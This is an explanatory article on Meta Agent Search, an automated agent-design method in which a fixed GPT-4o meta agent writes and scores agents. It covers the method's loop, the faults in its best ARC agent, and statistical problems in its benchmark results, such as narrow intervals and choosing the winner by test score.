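# Meta Agent Search: a fixed AI designer that writes new agents

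## What Meta Agent Search is and where it came from

Meta Agent Search is an algorithm for designing AI agents automatically. A language model writes the code of a new agent, the algorithm tests that agent on sample questions and stores its code and score, and the model then writes another agent using the stored ones as reference. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, presented it as one of the first algorithms in a research area they called by the same name, or ADAS for short. Later papers often use "ADAS" for the algorithm too. The three researchers worked at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Canada. Their paper appeared in August 2024 and won one of three outstanding paper awards at *Synergizing Reasoning and Decision-Making in Open-World Environments* (2024), a workshop at the NeurIPS conference. It then appeared at ICLR, a leading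 machine-learning conference, in 2025.

### Agents and the designs people wrote by hand

A foundation model is a large pretrained model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, that produces text or code in response to a prompt. Hu and colleagues define an agent as a program that calls a foundation model one or more times, sometimes with tools such as a code interpreter, to solve a task. They concede that the field has no agreed definition. Theirs is broad enough to include both a single call with a well-chosen instruction and a program that makes twenty calls, with some used to review the drafts from others. The blogger at emptysqua.re, in *review automated design of agentic systems*, prefers the term "sub-agents" for the inner calls, but the paper uses "agent" only for the whole program.

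The original experiments used two foundation models. GPT-4o was the meta agent, which writes new agents, known as discovered agents. GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, was the executor model, which the discovered agents call to answer questions.

Before Meta Agent Search, people wrote agent designs by hand, and four of those designs recur throughout the literature. The oldest is chain-of-thought, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples into the prompt with the reasoning spelled out. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after ordinary examples and 9, the correct answer, after examples with reasoning. When the model gave its reasoning only after its answer, it did about as well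 as with no reasoning. Hu and colleagues use a simpler version that replaces the worked examples with an instruction to think step by step.

Self-consistency samples several chain-of-thought answers to the same question and keeps the most common one. It assumes that correct lines of reasoning agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones do. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) took 40 samples per question from PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting only works when answers can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters can. Hu and colleagues draw five samples and combine them either by vote or by asking the model to choose.

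In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model drafts an answer, criticises it and uses the criticism to rewrite it. This takes three prompts and no training. The version in Hu and colleagues' experiments allows up to five rewrites and stops early if the model judges the answer correct when criticising it. LLM Debate gives several model calls different roles, such as physics expert and chemistry expert, and has them debate an answer, for two rounds in the same experiments.

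Hu and colleagues add three less familiar designs. Quality-Diversity collects deliberately different answers and then combines them, Step-back Abstraction first prompts for the principles behind a question, and Role Assignment picks an expert persona to answer it.

In the standard set-up, these hand-written agents fill the archive, the growing list of agents and scores that the meta agent sees, before the search begins. They are also the baselines that the discovered agents have to beat. So when a discovered agent outscores Self-Refine, the model that wrote it had already seen Self-Refine's code and score. Hu and colleagues call the baselines "state-of-the-art", which they explain means widely used designs that represent important practices in the field. They also rebuilt all of them in their own small framework. Beating them therefore means outperforming well-known patterns under equal conditions,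 which is a weaker result than beating the best system anyone had tuned for a given benchmark.

### The case for automating the work

People developed all of these designs by trial and error. Hu and colleagues argue that this will not scale, because many useful building blocks remain undiscovered, and even once they are found, combining them for each application takes slow manual tuning. They expect automated design to overtake manual design because learned designs have tended to replace hand-made ones in the history of machine learning.

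The historical claim comes from *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), and its clearest example is computer vision. For years researchers wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand, such as HOG and SIFT, and trained learning algorithms only on the detectors' outputs. From about 2012 neural networks learned the features directly from images and did better. Clune expected learned components to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning itself. Most of the field, on Clune's account, follows a "manual" path with two phases. Researchers first find the pieces of intelligence one paper at a time, then somehow assemble dozens or hundreds of them into a working whole. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of this as possible automatically. It would need three "pillars": learned architectures, learned learning algorithms, and automatically generated training environments. As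 evidence that this can work, Clune cites Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced the human mind but took an enormous amount of computation. Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that the automated path was more likely to reach general AI first.

The argument for automated agent design is this same argument on a smaller scale, including the worry about assembling the pieces. Hu and colleagues place their work under the first two pillars. The search learns an architecture, in this case the structure of an agent, and they count the meta agent's use of earlier attempts in its prompt as a form of learning to learn.

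The change in computer vision came from training, in which an algorithm adjusted millions of numerical weights against labelled images. Meta Agent Search instead automates the work of a programmer, without training either of its foundation models. A closer precedent is neural architecture search, the automatic design of a neural network's layout, which Elsken, Metzen and Hutter surveyed in *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). Researchers were using genetic algorithms to design network layouts by 1989. The field became mainstream after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le got competitive results in 2017 with a search that ran on 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks.

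That field did produce networks that beat hand-designed ones, but much of the success seems to have come from the sets of layouts that experts had prepared for the search, and less from the search methods. In one comparison that Elsken and colleagues report, sophisticated search methods reached about 3.5% error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, while picking layouts at random reached about 4%. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found an even smaller gap. Random search that abandoned weak candidates early had 2.85% error on the same images, against a published 2.89% for a leading method called ENAS, although the best method of the time stayed ahead. They also examined 12 recent papers from top conferences and could not have reproduced any of them exactly from the published materials. Similarly, a good score for a discovered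 agent doesn't show that the search method was responsible, since a capable model asked for 30 agent designs without an archive might also produce a good one.

### Search space, search algorithm, evaluation function

Neural architecture search also supplied the formal framework. Elsken and colleagues sort its methods by search space, search strategy and performance estimation. Hu and colleagues apply this scheme to agents. A search algorithm explores a search space *A* for an agent *a* with the highest possible score *f(a)* on an evaluation function. The search space determines which agents the method can represent. The search algorithm selects which to try next, and has to balance refining what already works against trying something new. The evaluation function could include cost, speed or safety, but in the original experiments it measures only performance.

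| Component | Neural architecture search | Prompt-only optimization | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | Layers of a network and their connections | Wording of the prompts in a fixed workflow | Python code of an agent |
| Search algorithm | Evolution, reinforcement learning, random choice and others | Often a foundation model that proposes new wordings | A foundation model that proposes new programs, with the archive in its prompt |
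| Evaluation function | Accuracy on held-out data, or a cheaper estimate of it | Score on sample questions | Score on a validation set, the questions reserved for use during the search |

The third and fourth columns differ mainly in the first row. OPRO is a prompt optimizer that Hu and colleagues use as a baseline. It already has a language model read past prompts and their scores and then propose a better prompt, according to *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026). Meta Agent Search does much the same with programs instead of prompts.

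The change matters because a prompt optimizer cannot alter an agent's structure. It can find a better phrase than "think step by step", but it cannot turn a single call into five calls and a count of votes, which self-consistency requires. Nor can it add a loop that runs until a critic accepts the answer, or a branch that sends hard questions elsewhere. Yue and colleagues, who surveyed 77 works on optimizing agent workflows, still regard prompt tuning as a necessary baseline because it needs few assumptions and often brings large gains quickly. They add that good prompts can make a poor workflow look competitive, which makes it hard to tell why a system works.

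Other methods fall in between. GPTSwarm represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are model calls and uses reinforcement learning to choose the connections. DyLAN does something similar with a network of agents. Both can change the order of work, but Hu and colleagues object that parts such as tool use stay fixed. According to *JudgeFlow* (2026), networks, graphs and code differ in how much they can represent, how easily people can read them, and how hard they are to optimize. Code can represent a lot and is easy to read, but it is hard to optimize.

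### What Turing completeness promises

Hu and colleagues justify their choice of code by noting that Python is Turing-complete, which means that a Python program can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. An agent is a computation that includes calls to a foundation model, so every possible agent can be written as a Python program, and a search over programs rules none of them out. They write that this "theoretically" allows the discovery of any agent. In their ICLR slides, Hu, Lu and Clune (2025) drop the qualifier and draw an arrow from Turing completeness to "ANY possible agents". *AgentFactory* (2026), a later system for optimizing agents, gives the same reason for using code.

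The argument is sound, but it concerns only what the search space contains, not whether a search will find a given agent, or find it soon. The original runs lasted 25 or 30 iterations in a space with no upper bound, where most possible programs crash or do nothing of interest. Yue and colleagues argue that a search space needs a useful bias, because search takes too many resources when most candidates are invalid or incoherent. Hu and colleagues call it inefficient to make the meta agent write everything from scratch, so they supply a framework of under 100 lines that handles chores such as querying a model and formatting prompts. The meta agent writes one function on top of it, the forward function, which takes a task and returns an answer.

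Most of the useful bias in the search comes from the meta agent. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of code, so it usually proposes plausible programs. Hu and colleagues list this among their reasons for preferring code to graphs, along with readability and the chance to build on existing software libraries. These practical reasons matter more than Turing completeness. But relying on GPT-4o also narrows the search to the programs it tends to write, even though a Turing-complete language can in theory express any algorithm. The blogger at emptysqua.re was struck by how human the discovered designs look, with their peer reviews, editorial boards and committees.

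The same blogger identifies a drawback of this freedom. A method that tunes the connections of a graph can estimate mathematically which small change would raise the score. Free-form programs have no such gradient, so progress depends on the meta agent's guesses about what to try next. Some later researchers have moved back toward smaller search spaces for similar reasons. *FlowBot* (2026), for instance, uses only simple chains of model calls, which lets it tune the chain and its individual steps closely together.

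### A designer that stays the same

Throughout a run, the meta agent keeps the same model, instructions and surrounding loop, and only the archive in its prompt grows. The discovered agents answer questions about maths or reading passages, but they never design the next agent. No step lets the meta agent edit its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper whose authors include all three of the original ones, describes the earlier method as generating agents "with a fixed meta-agent". Hu and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that the meta agent is itself an agent, so the same method could in principle improve it, but they leave this "higher-order ADAS" to future work.

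In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Clune's AI-generating algorithm was meant to bootstrap itself in roughly this way. The meta agent never changes, so it looks like a poor candidate for this, though it might design better agents late in a run simply because the archive gives it more examples to read.

Because the designer stays fixed, the value of a run lies in the agents it produces. That value depends on transfer, meaning whether a discovered agent still works, with its code unchanged, on a domain or executor model it was not searched on. Clune argued that learned systems are both more accurate and more general than hand-made ones, and neural architecture search offers an encouraging precedent. Elsken and colleagues recount that Zoph and others searched for small network blocks on CIFAR-10, then stacked them into larger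 networks that set a record on the much bigger ImageNet dataset. An agent that captures a broadly useful way of organising model calls could be worth far more than the search that found it, but one that only compensates for the weaknesses of GPT-3.5 loses its value once people stop using that model.

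## How the meta agent writes, checks and stores an agent

Meta Agent Search repeats one cycle for a fixed number of iterations. The pseudocode that Hu and colleagues give for it comes to this:

```
archive = hand-written agents, each with its validation score
repeat N times:                  # N = 25 on ARC, 30 elsewhere
    meta agent reads the archive and writes a thought, a name and code
    meta agent revises the draft         # is it new? does it work?
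    meta agent revises it once more      # does it repeat known mistakes?
    run the code on the validation set
    if it crashes, meta agent repairs it and the run starts again

# at most 5 repairs
    add the agent and its score to the archive
return the archive
```

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. "Elsewhere" covers four sets of questions: DROP (reading comprehension), MGSM (grade-school maths in several languages), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each search is separate, so the agents GPT-4o wrote for maths never appear in the archive for science. The algorithm returns the whole archive, and the researchers choose agents from it afterwards.

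### The framework the agents run on

The meta agent's prompt includes the source code of the small framework, and a new agent needs only its own forward function. The framework has two main parts, `Info` and `FM_Module`. `Info` is a labelled record that holds one piece of information, such as the task or a model's reply, along with its name, its author and the round it came from. `FM_Module` wraps a call to the executor model. Creating a module requires a name and a list of the fields the reply should contain. The role, model and temperature (which controls how random the reply is) are optional, and default to "helpful assistant", GPT-3.5 and 0.5.

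When an agent calls a module, the framework builds the prompt. It puts the role in the opening system message, asks for a reply in JSON (a text format for labelled data), sets out each input record under a heading that gives its name and author, and adds the instruction. It then turns the reply back into `Info` records, so the output of one module can go straight into another. In this framework, chain-of-thought needs only a few lines:

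```python
def forward(self, taskInfo):
    solver = FM_Module(['thinking', 'answer'], 'Solver')
    thinking, answer = solver([taskInfo], 'Reason step by step, then answer.')
    return answer
```

Everything else is ordinary Python. Self-Refine, for example, is a solver module and a critic module inside a `for` loop, with an `if` that ends the loop when the critic's output marks the answer as correct.

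ARC agents write a program that turns the input grid into the output grid, so the framework has two more functions for ARC. One runs the program on the puzzle's solved examples and reports which ones it gets right. The other runs it on the test grid to produce the answer. An ARC agent can therefore check its work before answering, which an agent answering a GPQA question cannot do.

### What the meta agent reads and writes

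The main prompt gives GPT-4o the role of an expert machine-learning researcher who tests agent designs. It then describes the domain and includes a sample question, which for MGSM is a Japanese word problem about the number of pets in a neighbourhood. The framework code, output instructions and archive follow.

The meta agent's prompt includes the full archive. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, describe the same loop with an added function that selects which stored agents the meta agent sees. In the original algorithm, that function selects all of them. The search on ARC starts with five hand-written agents and the others with seven, so by the last iteration GPT-4o's prompt contains 29 or 36 programs. El and colleagues found that the cost of designing an agent rises linearly over a run as this prompt gets longer.

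The prompt ends with the assignment to "maximize the specified performance metrics by proposing interestingly new agents". It encourages GPT-4o to look for lessons and "stepping stones" in the archive and to borrow from academic papers, including papers from other fields. Other search methods often have an explicit rule for how much to explore, but this assignment gives no formula for trading a high score against novelty. GPT-4o decides whether to improve the best agent so far or try something unlike it, and it also judges what counts as interesting. Hu and colleagues take this idea from research on open-ended search, where algorithms keep producing new things without a fixed end point, guided by people's sense of what is interesting. They describe their search algorithm as relatively simple and suggest more careful ones as future work.

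GPT-4o replies with three fields. The first, "thought", explains what is worth trying next, the general idea of the design, and the steps to implement it. The second names the agent, and the third contains the complete forward function. The explanation comes before the code, the same order that mattered in Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought experiments.

The output instructions also list wrong implementations. Hu and colleagues collected common mistakes that the meta agent made and found that including them in the prompt improved the code. This is the kind of manual tuning that the method is supposed to replace, although they only had to do it for the designer and not for every agent.

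### Two reviews before the first test

GPT-4o reviews its first draft in two rounds of self-reflection before the agent is tested. In the first round, it compares the draft's implementation with those in the archive to decide whether the design is new. If it isn't, GPT-4o proposes another one. It also looks for bugs, redundant steps and improvements that wouldn't change the overall design. In the second round, it checks the code again against the list of wrong implementations.

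The meta agent is therefore itself a small hand-written agent. It drafts, criticises and rewrites, much as Self-Refine does, with the number of rewrites set in advance. The first round can replace a design completely, so the design tested may not be based on GPT-4o's original idea. But the same model writes and reviews the draft, and it has no test results to guide the review.

### Scoring and repair

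The algorithm then runs the forward function on the validation set. For ARC, this set is 20 puzzles with grids no larger than five by five. Hu and colleagues took them from the easy public training set because the full benchmark was too hard for the models they used. Each agent attempts every puzzle five times, since a model's answer can vary between attempts. GPQA has 32 validation questions, also attempted five times. The other three domains have 128 questions each, attempted once.

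The score is the share of correct answers, or on DROP the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer. Each score comes with a 95% bootstrap confidence interval. To compute it, a program draws many random samples from the agent's results, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score for each sample, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of those scores. On 128 questions, an agent with 50% accuracy has an interval of roughly nine points either way. Two agents in the archive whose scores differ by a few points could easily be equally good, and GPT-4o has to use these imprecise scores to decide what to build on.

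If the code crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries to fix the program while keeping the same idea. The paper's pseudocode and appendix allow up to five repairs, but its main text gives three. Including the draft and two reflections, each iteration takes three to eight calls to GPT-4o, or at most 200 over the 25 iterations on ARC. Testing takes far more calls. An agent that makes 41 calls per puzzle needs 820 calls to GPT-3.5 for one pass through the ARC validation set and 4,100 for all five passes. Evaluating the discovered agents accounts for most of a run's cost.

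Every iteration runs code that a model has just written. Hu and colleagues therefore ran all of it in containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer, and inspected it by hand for harmful behaviour. In their public code repository, they warn users that such code could still act destructively because of the model's limited capability or alignment, although they consider openly malicious actions highly unlikely.

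The repair step only responds to crashes. A program that runs without crashing but doesn't work as intended still gets a score, and GPT-4o never sees a record of what happened inside it. Much can go unnoticed as a result, as the best ARC agent shows. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a bare score "misses a lot of information" and propose letting the meta agent read detailed logs.

After testing, the agent enters the archive with its score, however low. When El and colleagues ran the loop, some of the designed agents scored zero on every question. The original method keeps weak agents deliberately, because an idea that fails in one program may be useful in a later one. Because they stay in the archive, GPT-4o has to read the failures each time it writes a new agent.

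### Inside the best agent for ARC

The most accurate agent on ARC, which GPT-4o named the Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent, scored 13.7% with GPT-3.5, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-written agent. A typical ARC puzzle shows three solved examples and a test grid. In one puzzle that the blogger at emptysqua.re works out, the rule is that every square next to a grey one becomes blue. The agent works on such a puzzle in five steps.

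1. **First attempts.** Five separate calls each reason about the puzzle and write a program. The agent runs every program on the three solved examples and discards any that gets none of them right.
2. **Human-like feedback.** For each surviving program, one call comments on it in the manner of a human reviewer.
3. **Expert feedback.** Three more calls comment on the same program. Their titles are Efficiency Expert, Readability Expert and Simplicity Expert.
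4. **Refinement.** The agent combines the comments into what it calls structured feedback and uses up to three calls to rewrite the program, running each new version on the examples.
5. **Final decision.** The agent sorts the refined programs by how many examples they solve and passes the top three to one last call, which writes the final program. The agent runs this on the test grid and returns the result.

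The number of model calls depends on how many first attempts survive. There are always five calls at the start and one at the end, and each survivor adds up to seven: one for human-like feedback, three for expert feedback and three for refinement. With *k* survivors the total is at most

6 + 7*k*,

which gives 41 calls when all five survive and 6 when none do. In the second case the last call receives only the puzzle, so the elaborate machinery amounts to five failed attempts and a fresh try.

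The same kind of count is possible for other agents whose code or design Hu and colleagues describe:

| Agent | Who wrote it | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | People | 1 |
| Self-consistency | People | 5, or 6 if a model call combines the answers |
| Self-Refine | People | 2 to 11 |
| Verified Multimodal Agent | Meta agent, for maths | 3 |
| Multi-Step Peer Review Agent | Meta agent, for science | 21 |
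| Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent | Meta agent, for ARC | 6 to 41 |

The Peer Review agent makes 21 model calls: four for experts in different fields to answer the question, twelve for each expert to critique the other three answers, four to revise the answers, and one to make the final decision. The Verified Multimodal Agent asks for a diagram of a maths problem, uses a second call to check it, and then uses the diagram to solve the problem. Despite its name, the agent works entirely in text, because GPT-3.5 cannot process or produce images.

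Discovered agents don't always need many model calls, but the best one on ARC can use eight times as many as self-consistency. The search scored the agents GPT-4o wrote only on performance, not on how many calls they made. Hu and colleagues did not give the hand-written agents the same number of calls, so it is unclear how much of the ARC agent's lead comes from its design and how much from having more attempts.

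#### Two faults that never caused a crash

The "structured feedback" in step 4 loses its sentence structure before it reaches the refinement call. To remove repeated comments, the code splits the combined comments into single words, puts them into a Python set and joins them again with spaces. A set keeps one copy of each item and has no reliable order. If a reviewer wrote, "The loop should start at row 1, not at row 0," the refinement call might receive "not 0. row start The 1, at loop should". Words such as "loop" or "row" may still help as hints, but the advice itself is lost.

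The second fault is that the three experts never receive their roles. `FM_Module` takes a name and a role as separate inputs, and only the role determines whom the model is told to act as. The printed code supplies each expert's title as the name and gives no role, so all three act as the default "helpful assistant". The code then stores their comments by role. Because the roles are identical, each comment overwrites the one before it, and only the last expert's feedback reaches the refinement step. When all five first attempts survive, ten of the 41 calls produce comments that the agent discards. GPT-4o could use the framework correctly, and did so in the Peer Review agent, where it passed the experts' roles in the right place.

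Neither fault raises an error, so neither triggers a repair. In the first round of reflection, GPT-4o was asked whether the code was "actually doing what it is supposed to do", but it fixed neither fault. The agent then scored well, so nothing triggered another check of its code.

The agent's success more likely comes from its simpler parts. It gives GPT-3.5 five chances to write a correct program. Running each attempt on the solved examples removes programs that are plainly wrong, without relying on a model's opinion. The ranking in step 5 uses the same check. However, the agent does not submit the program that did best on the examples. It has the last call write another one and submits that one without testing it on the examples.

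The blogger at emptysqua.re doubted the experts for a different reason. ARC checks only whether the output grid is correct, so a program's efficiency and readability cannot directly affect the score. The blogger guessed that advice about simplicity might still help, since a simpler rule is less likely to fit only the positions in the examples, and that GPT-4o included code-quality experts because its training rewarded good coding practice. The blogger asked for an ablation, an experiment that removes the experts one at a time to see whether the score falls. That experiment is more pressing because the printed code shows that the winning agent already lacks most of the expert feedback.

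### Where the design came from

Hu and colleagues trace the best agent back through the archive. In iteration 3, GPT-4o wrote an agent that generates several chain-of-thought answers, refines them and combines the best. Later designs tended to reuse this pattern. Iteration 5 introduced several kinds of feedback, iteration 11 added experts who judge specific traits such as efficiency and simplicity, and iteration 12 added simulated human feedback. The best agent combines all of these. According to Hu and colleagues, the three feedback ideas did not score well when they first appeared, and became useful only when a later program combined them. They compare this to crossover in evolution, where offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes.

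This is their main example of why the archive keeps everything. It is a reasonable account of where the program's text came from, since GPT-4o had the earlier agents in its prompt and the resemblance is close. The iteration 3 design itself looks like a combination of self-consistency and Self-Refine, two agents that people had put in the archive at the start.

The account is weaker as an explanation of the score. The two faults damage the parts of the program that correspond to the ideas from iterations 5 and 11, so the presence of those ideas in the code does not show that they contributed much. The account also covers only one run, and any model that keeps reusing the same patterns would produce a sequence of similar designs. Only a comparison with a meta agent that cannot see its earlier work can show whether the similarity comes from seeing that work or from this kind of repetition. El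 and colleagues later made that comparison.

### What changes during a run and what does not

| Part of the system | What happens to it during a run |
|---|---|
| Archive | Grows as new agents and their scores enter |
| Meta agent's model, GPT-4o | Keeps the same weights |
| Meta agent's prompts | Keep the same wording, with the current archive, draft or error message filled in |
| Loop | Keeps two reflections and the same limit on repairs |
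| Framework and tool functions | Stay as people wrote them |
| Scoring rule | Stays the same |
| Executor model, GPT-3.5 | Keeps the same weights |

The system can keep what it learns during a run only as text in the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026), a later paper on meta agents that can also improve themselves, holds the meta agent fixed in some experiments to measure separately how well that agent improves others.

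People set everything in the table except the new archive entries. According to the instructions provided with Hu and colleagues' code, a user who moves the search to a new domain changes the function that scores agents, rewrites the parts of the prompts that describe the domain, and considers adding basic functions for the agents to call. People therefore decide what counts as success before the meta agent writes any code, and no step lets it propose a different test.

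Hu and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 to run the agents to save money, so GPT-4o writes procedures for a weaker model to follow. A better procedure raises GPT-3.5's score but gives GPT-4o no new ability, because GPT-4o does not run its earlier agents when it writes a new one.

The framework reinforces this separation by not giving the forward function the archive, the scoring function, or any way to submit a new agent. The Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent writes programs, but they transform grids of coloured squares rather than define new agents. Even the best agent in the archive can influence the next design only as an example for GPT-4o to read.

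## What the search found and whether the gains hold up

On all five of Hu and colleagues' benchmarks, the best discovered agent scored higher than every hand-written agent. All the agents used GPT-3.5 to answer the questions. The scores date from 2024 and are percentages of correct answers, except on DROP, where they are F1 scores out of 100. The figures after the ± signs are 95% bootstrap intervals.

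| Benchmark | Test questions | Best hand-written agent | Best discovered agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60, five attempts each | 8.0 ± 3.2 (self-consistency) | 13.7 ± 3.9 | 5.7 |
| DROP | 800 | 65.8 ± 0.9 (Role Assignment) | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 13.6 |
| MGSM | 800 | 39.0 ± 3.4 (LLM Debate) | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 14.4 |
| MMLU | 800 | 65.9 ± 3.2 (self-consistency) | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 3.7 |
| GPQA | 166, five attempts each | 31.6 ± 3.2 (Self-Refine) | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 3.0 |

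The gains are largest on DROP and MGSM, at about 14 points, which is well outside the intervals. On ARC, the gain from 8.0% to 13.7% is 17 more correct answers in 300 attempts (41 instead of 24). On MMLU and GPQA, the gain is three or four points, and the intervals overlap. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the best discovered agent scores less than ten points above that.

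The prompt optimizer OPRO scored 67.6% on MMLU and 32.9% on GPQA, which cuts the discovered agents' already small leads to 2.0 and 1.7 points. On DROP it scored 69.1, 10.3 points behind them. It fell behind the best hand-written agent only on MGSM, where it scored 30.6%. In their results table, Hu and colleagues bold the top score and any other score inside its interval. By that rule, OPRO shares first place on MMLU and GPQA, and Self-Refine shares it on GPQA. The evidence that searching over whole programs beats searching over prompts therefore comes mainly from DROP and MGSM.

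Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to gaps in GPT-3.5's knowledge. Science and general-knowledge questions often require facts that the model doesn't have, and no way of arranging calls to it can supply them. In reading and maths, the model mostly has the knowledge it needs, so its errors are slips that a well-designed agent can catch. They expected the problem to diminish as models improved. If so, better models should bring larger gains on benchmarks such as GPQA, which later experiments tested.

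One run of search and evaluation cost about $500 in OpenAI fees on ARC and about $300 on each of the other benchmarks. Hu and colleagues noted that GPT-4o mini, which was available by then, performed better than GPT-3.5 at less than a third of the price.

### What the margins of error leave out

The published intervals for ARC and GPQA are probably too narrow. The GPQA interval of 3.2 points comes from treating five attempts at each of 166 questions as 830 separate questions. The attempts are not independent, because a model that answers a question correctly once will often do so again. If all five attempts always agreed, the interval would be 7.2 points. The same reasoning puts the ARC interval between the published 3.9 points and 8.7 points. Comparing two agents on the same questions cancels some of this uncertainty, since a hard question is hard for both, but the paper gives no intervals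 for the differences.

The DROP interval looks too narrow for another reason. For 800 questions to give an interval of 0.8 points, the scores on individual questions would typically have to lie within about 12 points of the average. But many DROP answers are a single number or name, which tends to score either 0 or 100. If every answer were either right or wrong, the interval would be about 2.8 points, and the gain of 13.6 points would still be well outside it.

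A larger omission is the variation between searches. The intervals describe how much one finished agent's score would change with different questions. They don't describe how much the result would change if GPT-4o started again and wrote 30 different agents. One experiment gives an idea of the possible size. Hu and colleagues repeated the searches with an empty archive, so that GPT-4o had no hand-written agents to read:

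| Benchmark | Search with hand-written agents in the archive | Search from an empty archive |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The search beat every hand-written agent even when it started from an empty archive, which counts in the method's favour. GPT-4o did not need their code in its prompt to produce something better, though it had surely seen the same designs in its training data. On MGSM, the search did 14.1 points better when its archive started empty than when it started with the hand-written agents. Hu and colleagues suggest that the lack of ready-made patterns encouraged more varied exploration, which may help in maths. The difference could also be luck. It is nearly as large as the 14.4-point gain over LLM Debate, but repeated searches of each kind would be needed to tell an effect of the starting archive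 from ordinary variation between runs.

### Choosing the winner by its test score

When a search produces 25 or 30 agents, the way researchers choose which one to report can inflate the score. The usual precaution is to choose the agent with the best validation score and run only that agent on the test set. Hu and colleagues ran all the discovered ARC agents on the test set, which let them plot how test accuracy changed over the search. They describe the three ARC agents they transferred to other models as those "with the best test accuracy". The 13.7% comes from the highest-scoring of these three.

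*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a re-evaluation led by researchers at Salesforce, reports that the original researchers confirmed in correspondence that they ran every candidate on the test set and published the highest score. This remark comes in a discussion of ARC, and the original paper does not explain how the researchers chose the winners on the other four benchmarks. GPT-4o never saw the test scores during the search, because the archive contains only validation scores. The problem arises after the search, when people use the test scores to choose which agent's result to publish.

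A made-up example shows how that step misleads. Suppose GPT-4o had written 30 agents for MGSM, each with a true accuracy of 50%. On 800 questions, their scores would still differ by chance, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, so some would score 49% and others 52%. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 30 scores would be, on average, 2.04 standard errors above the true accuracy, or 53.6%. On a new set of questions, that "best" agent would average 50%.

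The same calculation works for each benchmark, because its published 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The best baseline was also chosen for its high score, from seven hand-written agents (five on ARC), so that score is inflated too, though by less.

| Benchmark | Reported gain | Expected inflation of the best discovered agent | Expected inflation of the best baseline |
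|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 5.7 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| DROP | 13.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| MGSM | 14.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| GPQA | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Selection cannot explain the gains on DROP and MGSM. Even with the wider DROP interval worked out above, it would account for about 3 of the 13.6 points gained. On MMLU and GPQA, the expected inflation in the winner's score is about as large as the whole gain. The baselines' scores are inflated too, so the bias in the difference is about one point, and the corrected gain is two or three points. But the difference between two agents on these benchmarks has a margin of error of about 4.5 points if their errors are independent, so the MMLU and GPQA results are compatible with no improvement.

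The gain on ARC is harder to judge. If all 25 discovered agents had a true accuracy of 8%, the best baseline's measured score, the highest score among them would average about 11%. The top three agents scored 13.7%, 13.3% and 12.7%, so some real improvement seems likely. But this calculation treats the five attempts at each puzzle as independent, and with only 60 puzzles the noise is probably larger.

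The inflation may be smaller than the table shows for two reasons. Agents from one archive resemble each other, so their errors are not fully independent and chance raises the top score less. And if one agent really is much better than the rest, its top score would owe little to luck. On ARC and GPQA, repeated attempts at the same questions make the true standard errors larger than the published ones, which increases the inflation and partly offsets these effects.

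Choosing by validation score would have removed the bias, but it would also have been a poor way to find the best ARC agent. With 20 validation puzzles, an agent with 10% accuracy solves about two per pass, so validation scores hardly distinguish good agents from mediocre ones. A search that relies on them will often select a mediocre agent. Taking the highest test score hides this weakness, which is part of the method's real performance.

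### How strong the baselines were

A gain can also be large because the starting point was low. The chain-of-thought agent in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which used GPT-3.5, answered 28.0% of the MGSM questions correctly. It got only 34.9% on GSM8K, which has similar problems in English, so the range of languages doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PaLM, a model from 2022, got 56.5% on GSM8K. The comparison is not exact, because PaLM's prompt contained worked examples, while the GPT-3.5 agent had none and also had to fit its reply into a JSON record. Still, 34.9% is low for GPT-3.5, which came out after PaLM and scored 69.5% on the same GSM8K questions with one of the agents from the MGSM search.

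Self-consistency was unusually weak as well. It added 0.2 points to chain-of-thought on MGSM and 2.9 points on GSM8K with five samples, whereas Wang and colleagues gained 17.9 points on GSM8K with 40. Some of that difference comes from the number of samples. The GPT-3.5 agent may also have made the same mistake in most of its samples, in which case voting would correct little.

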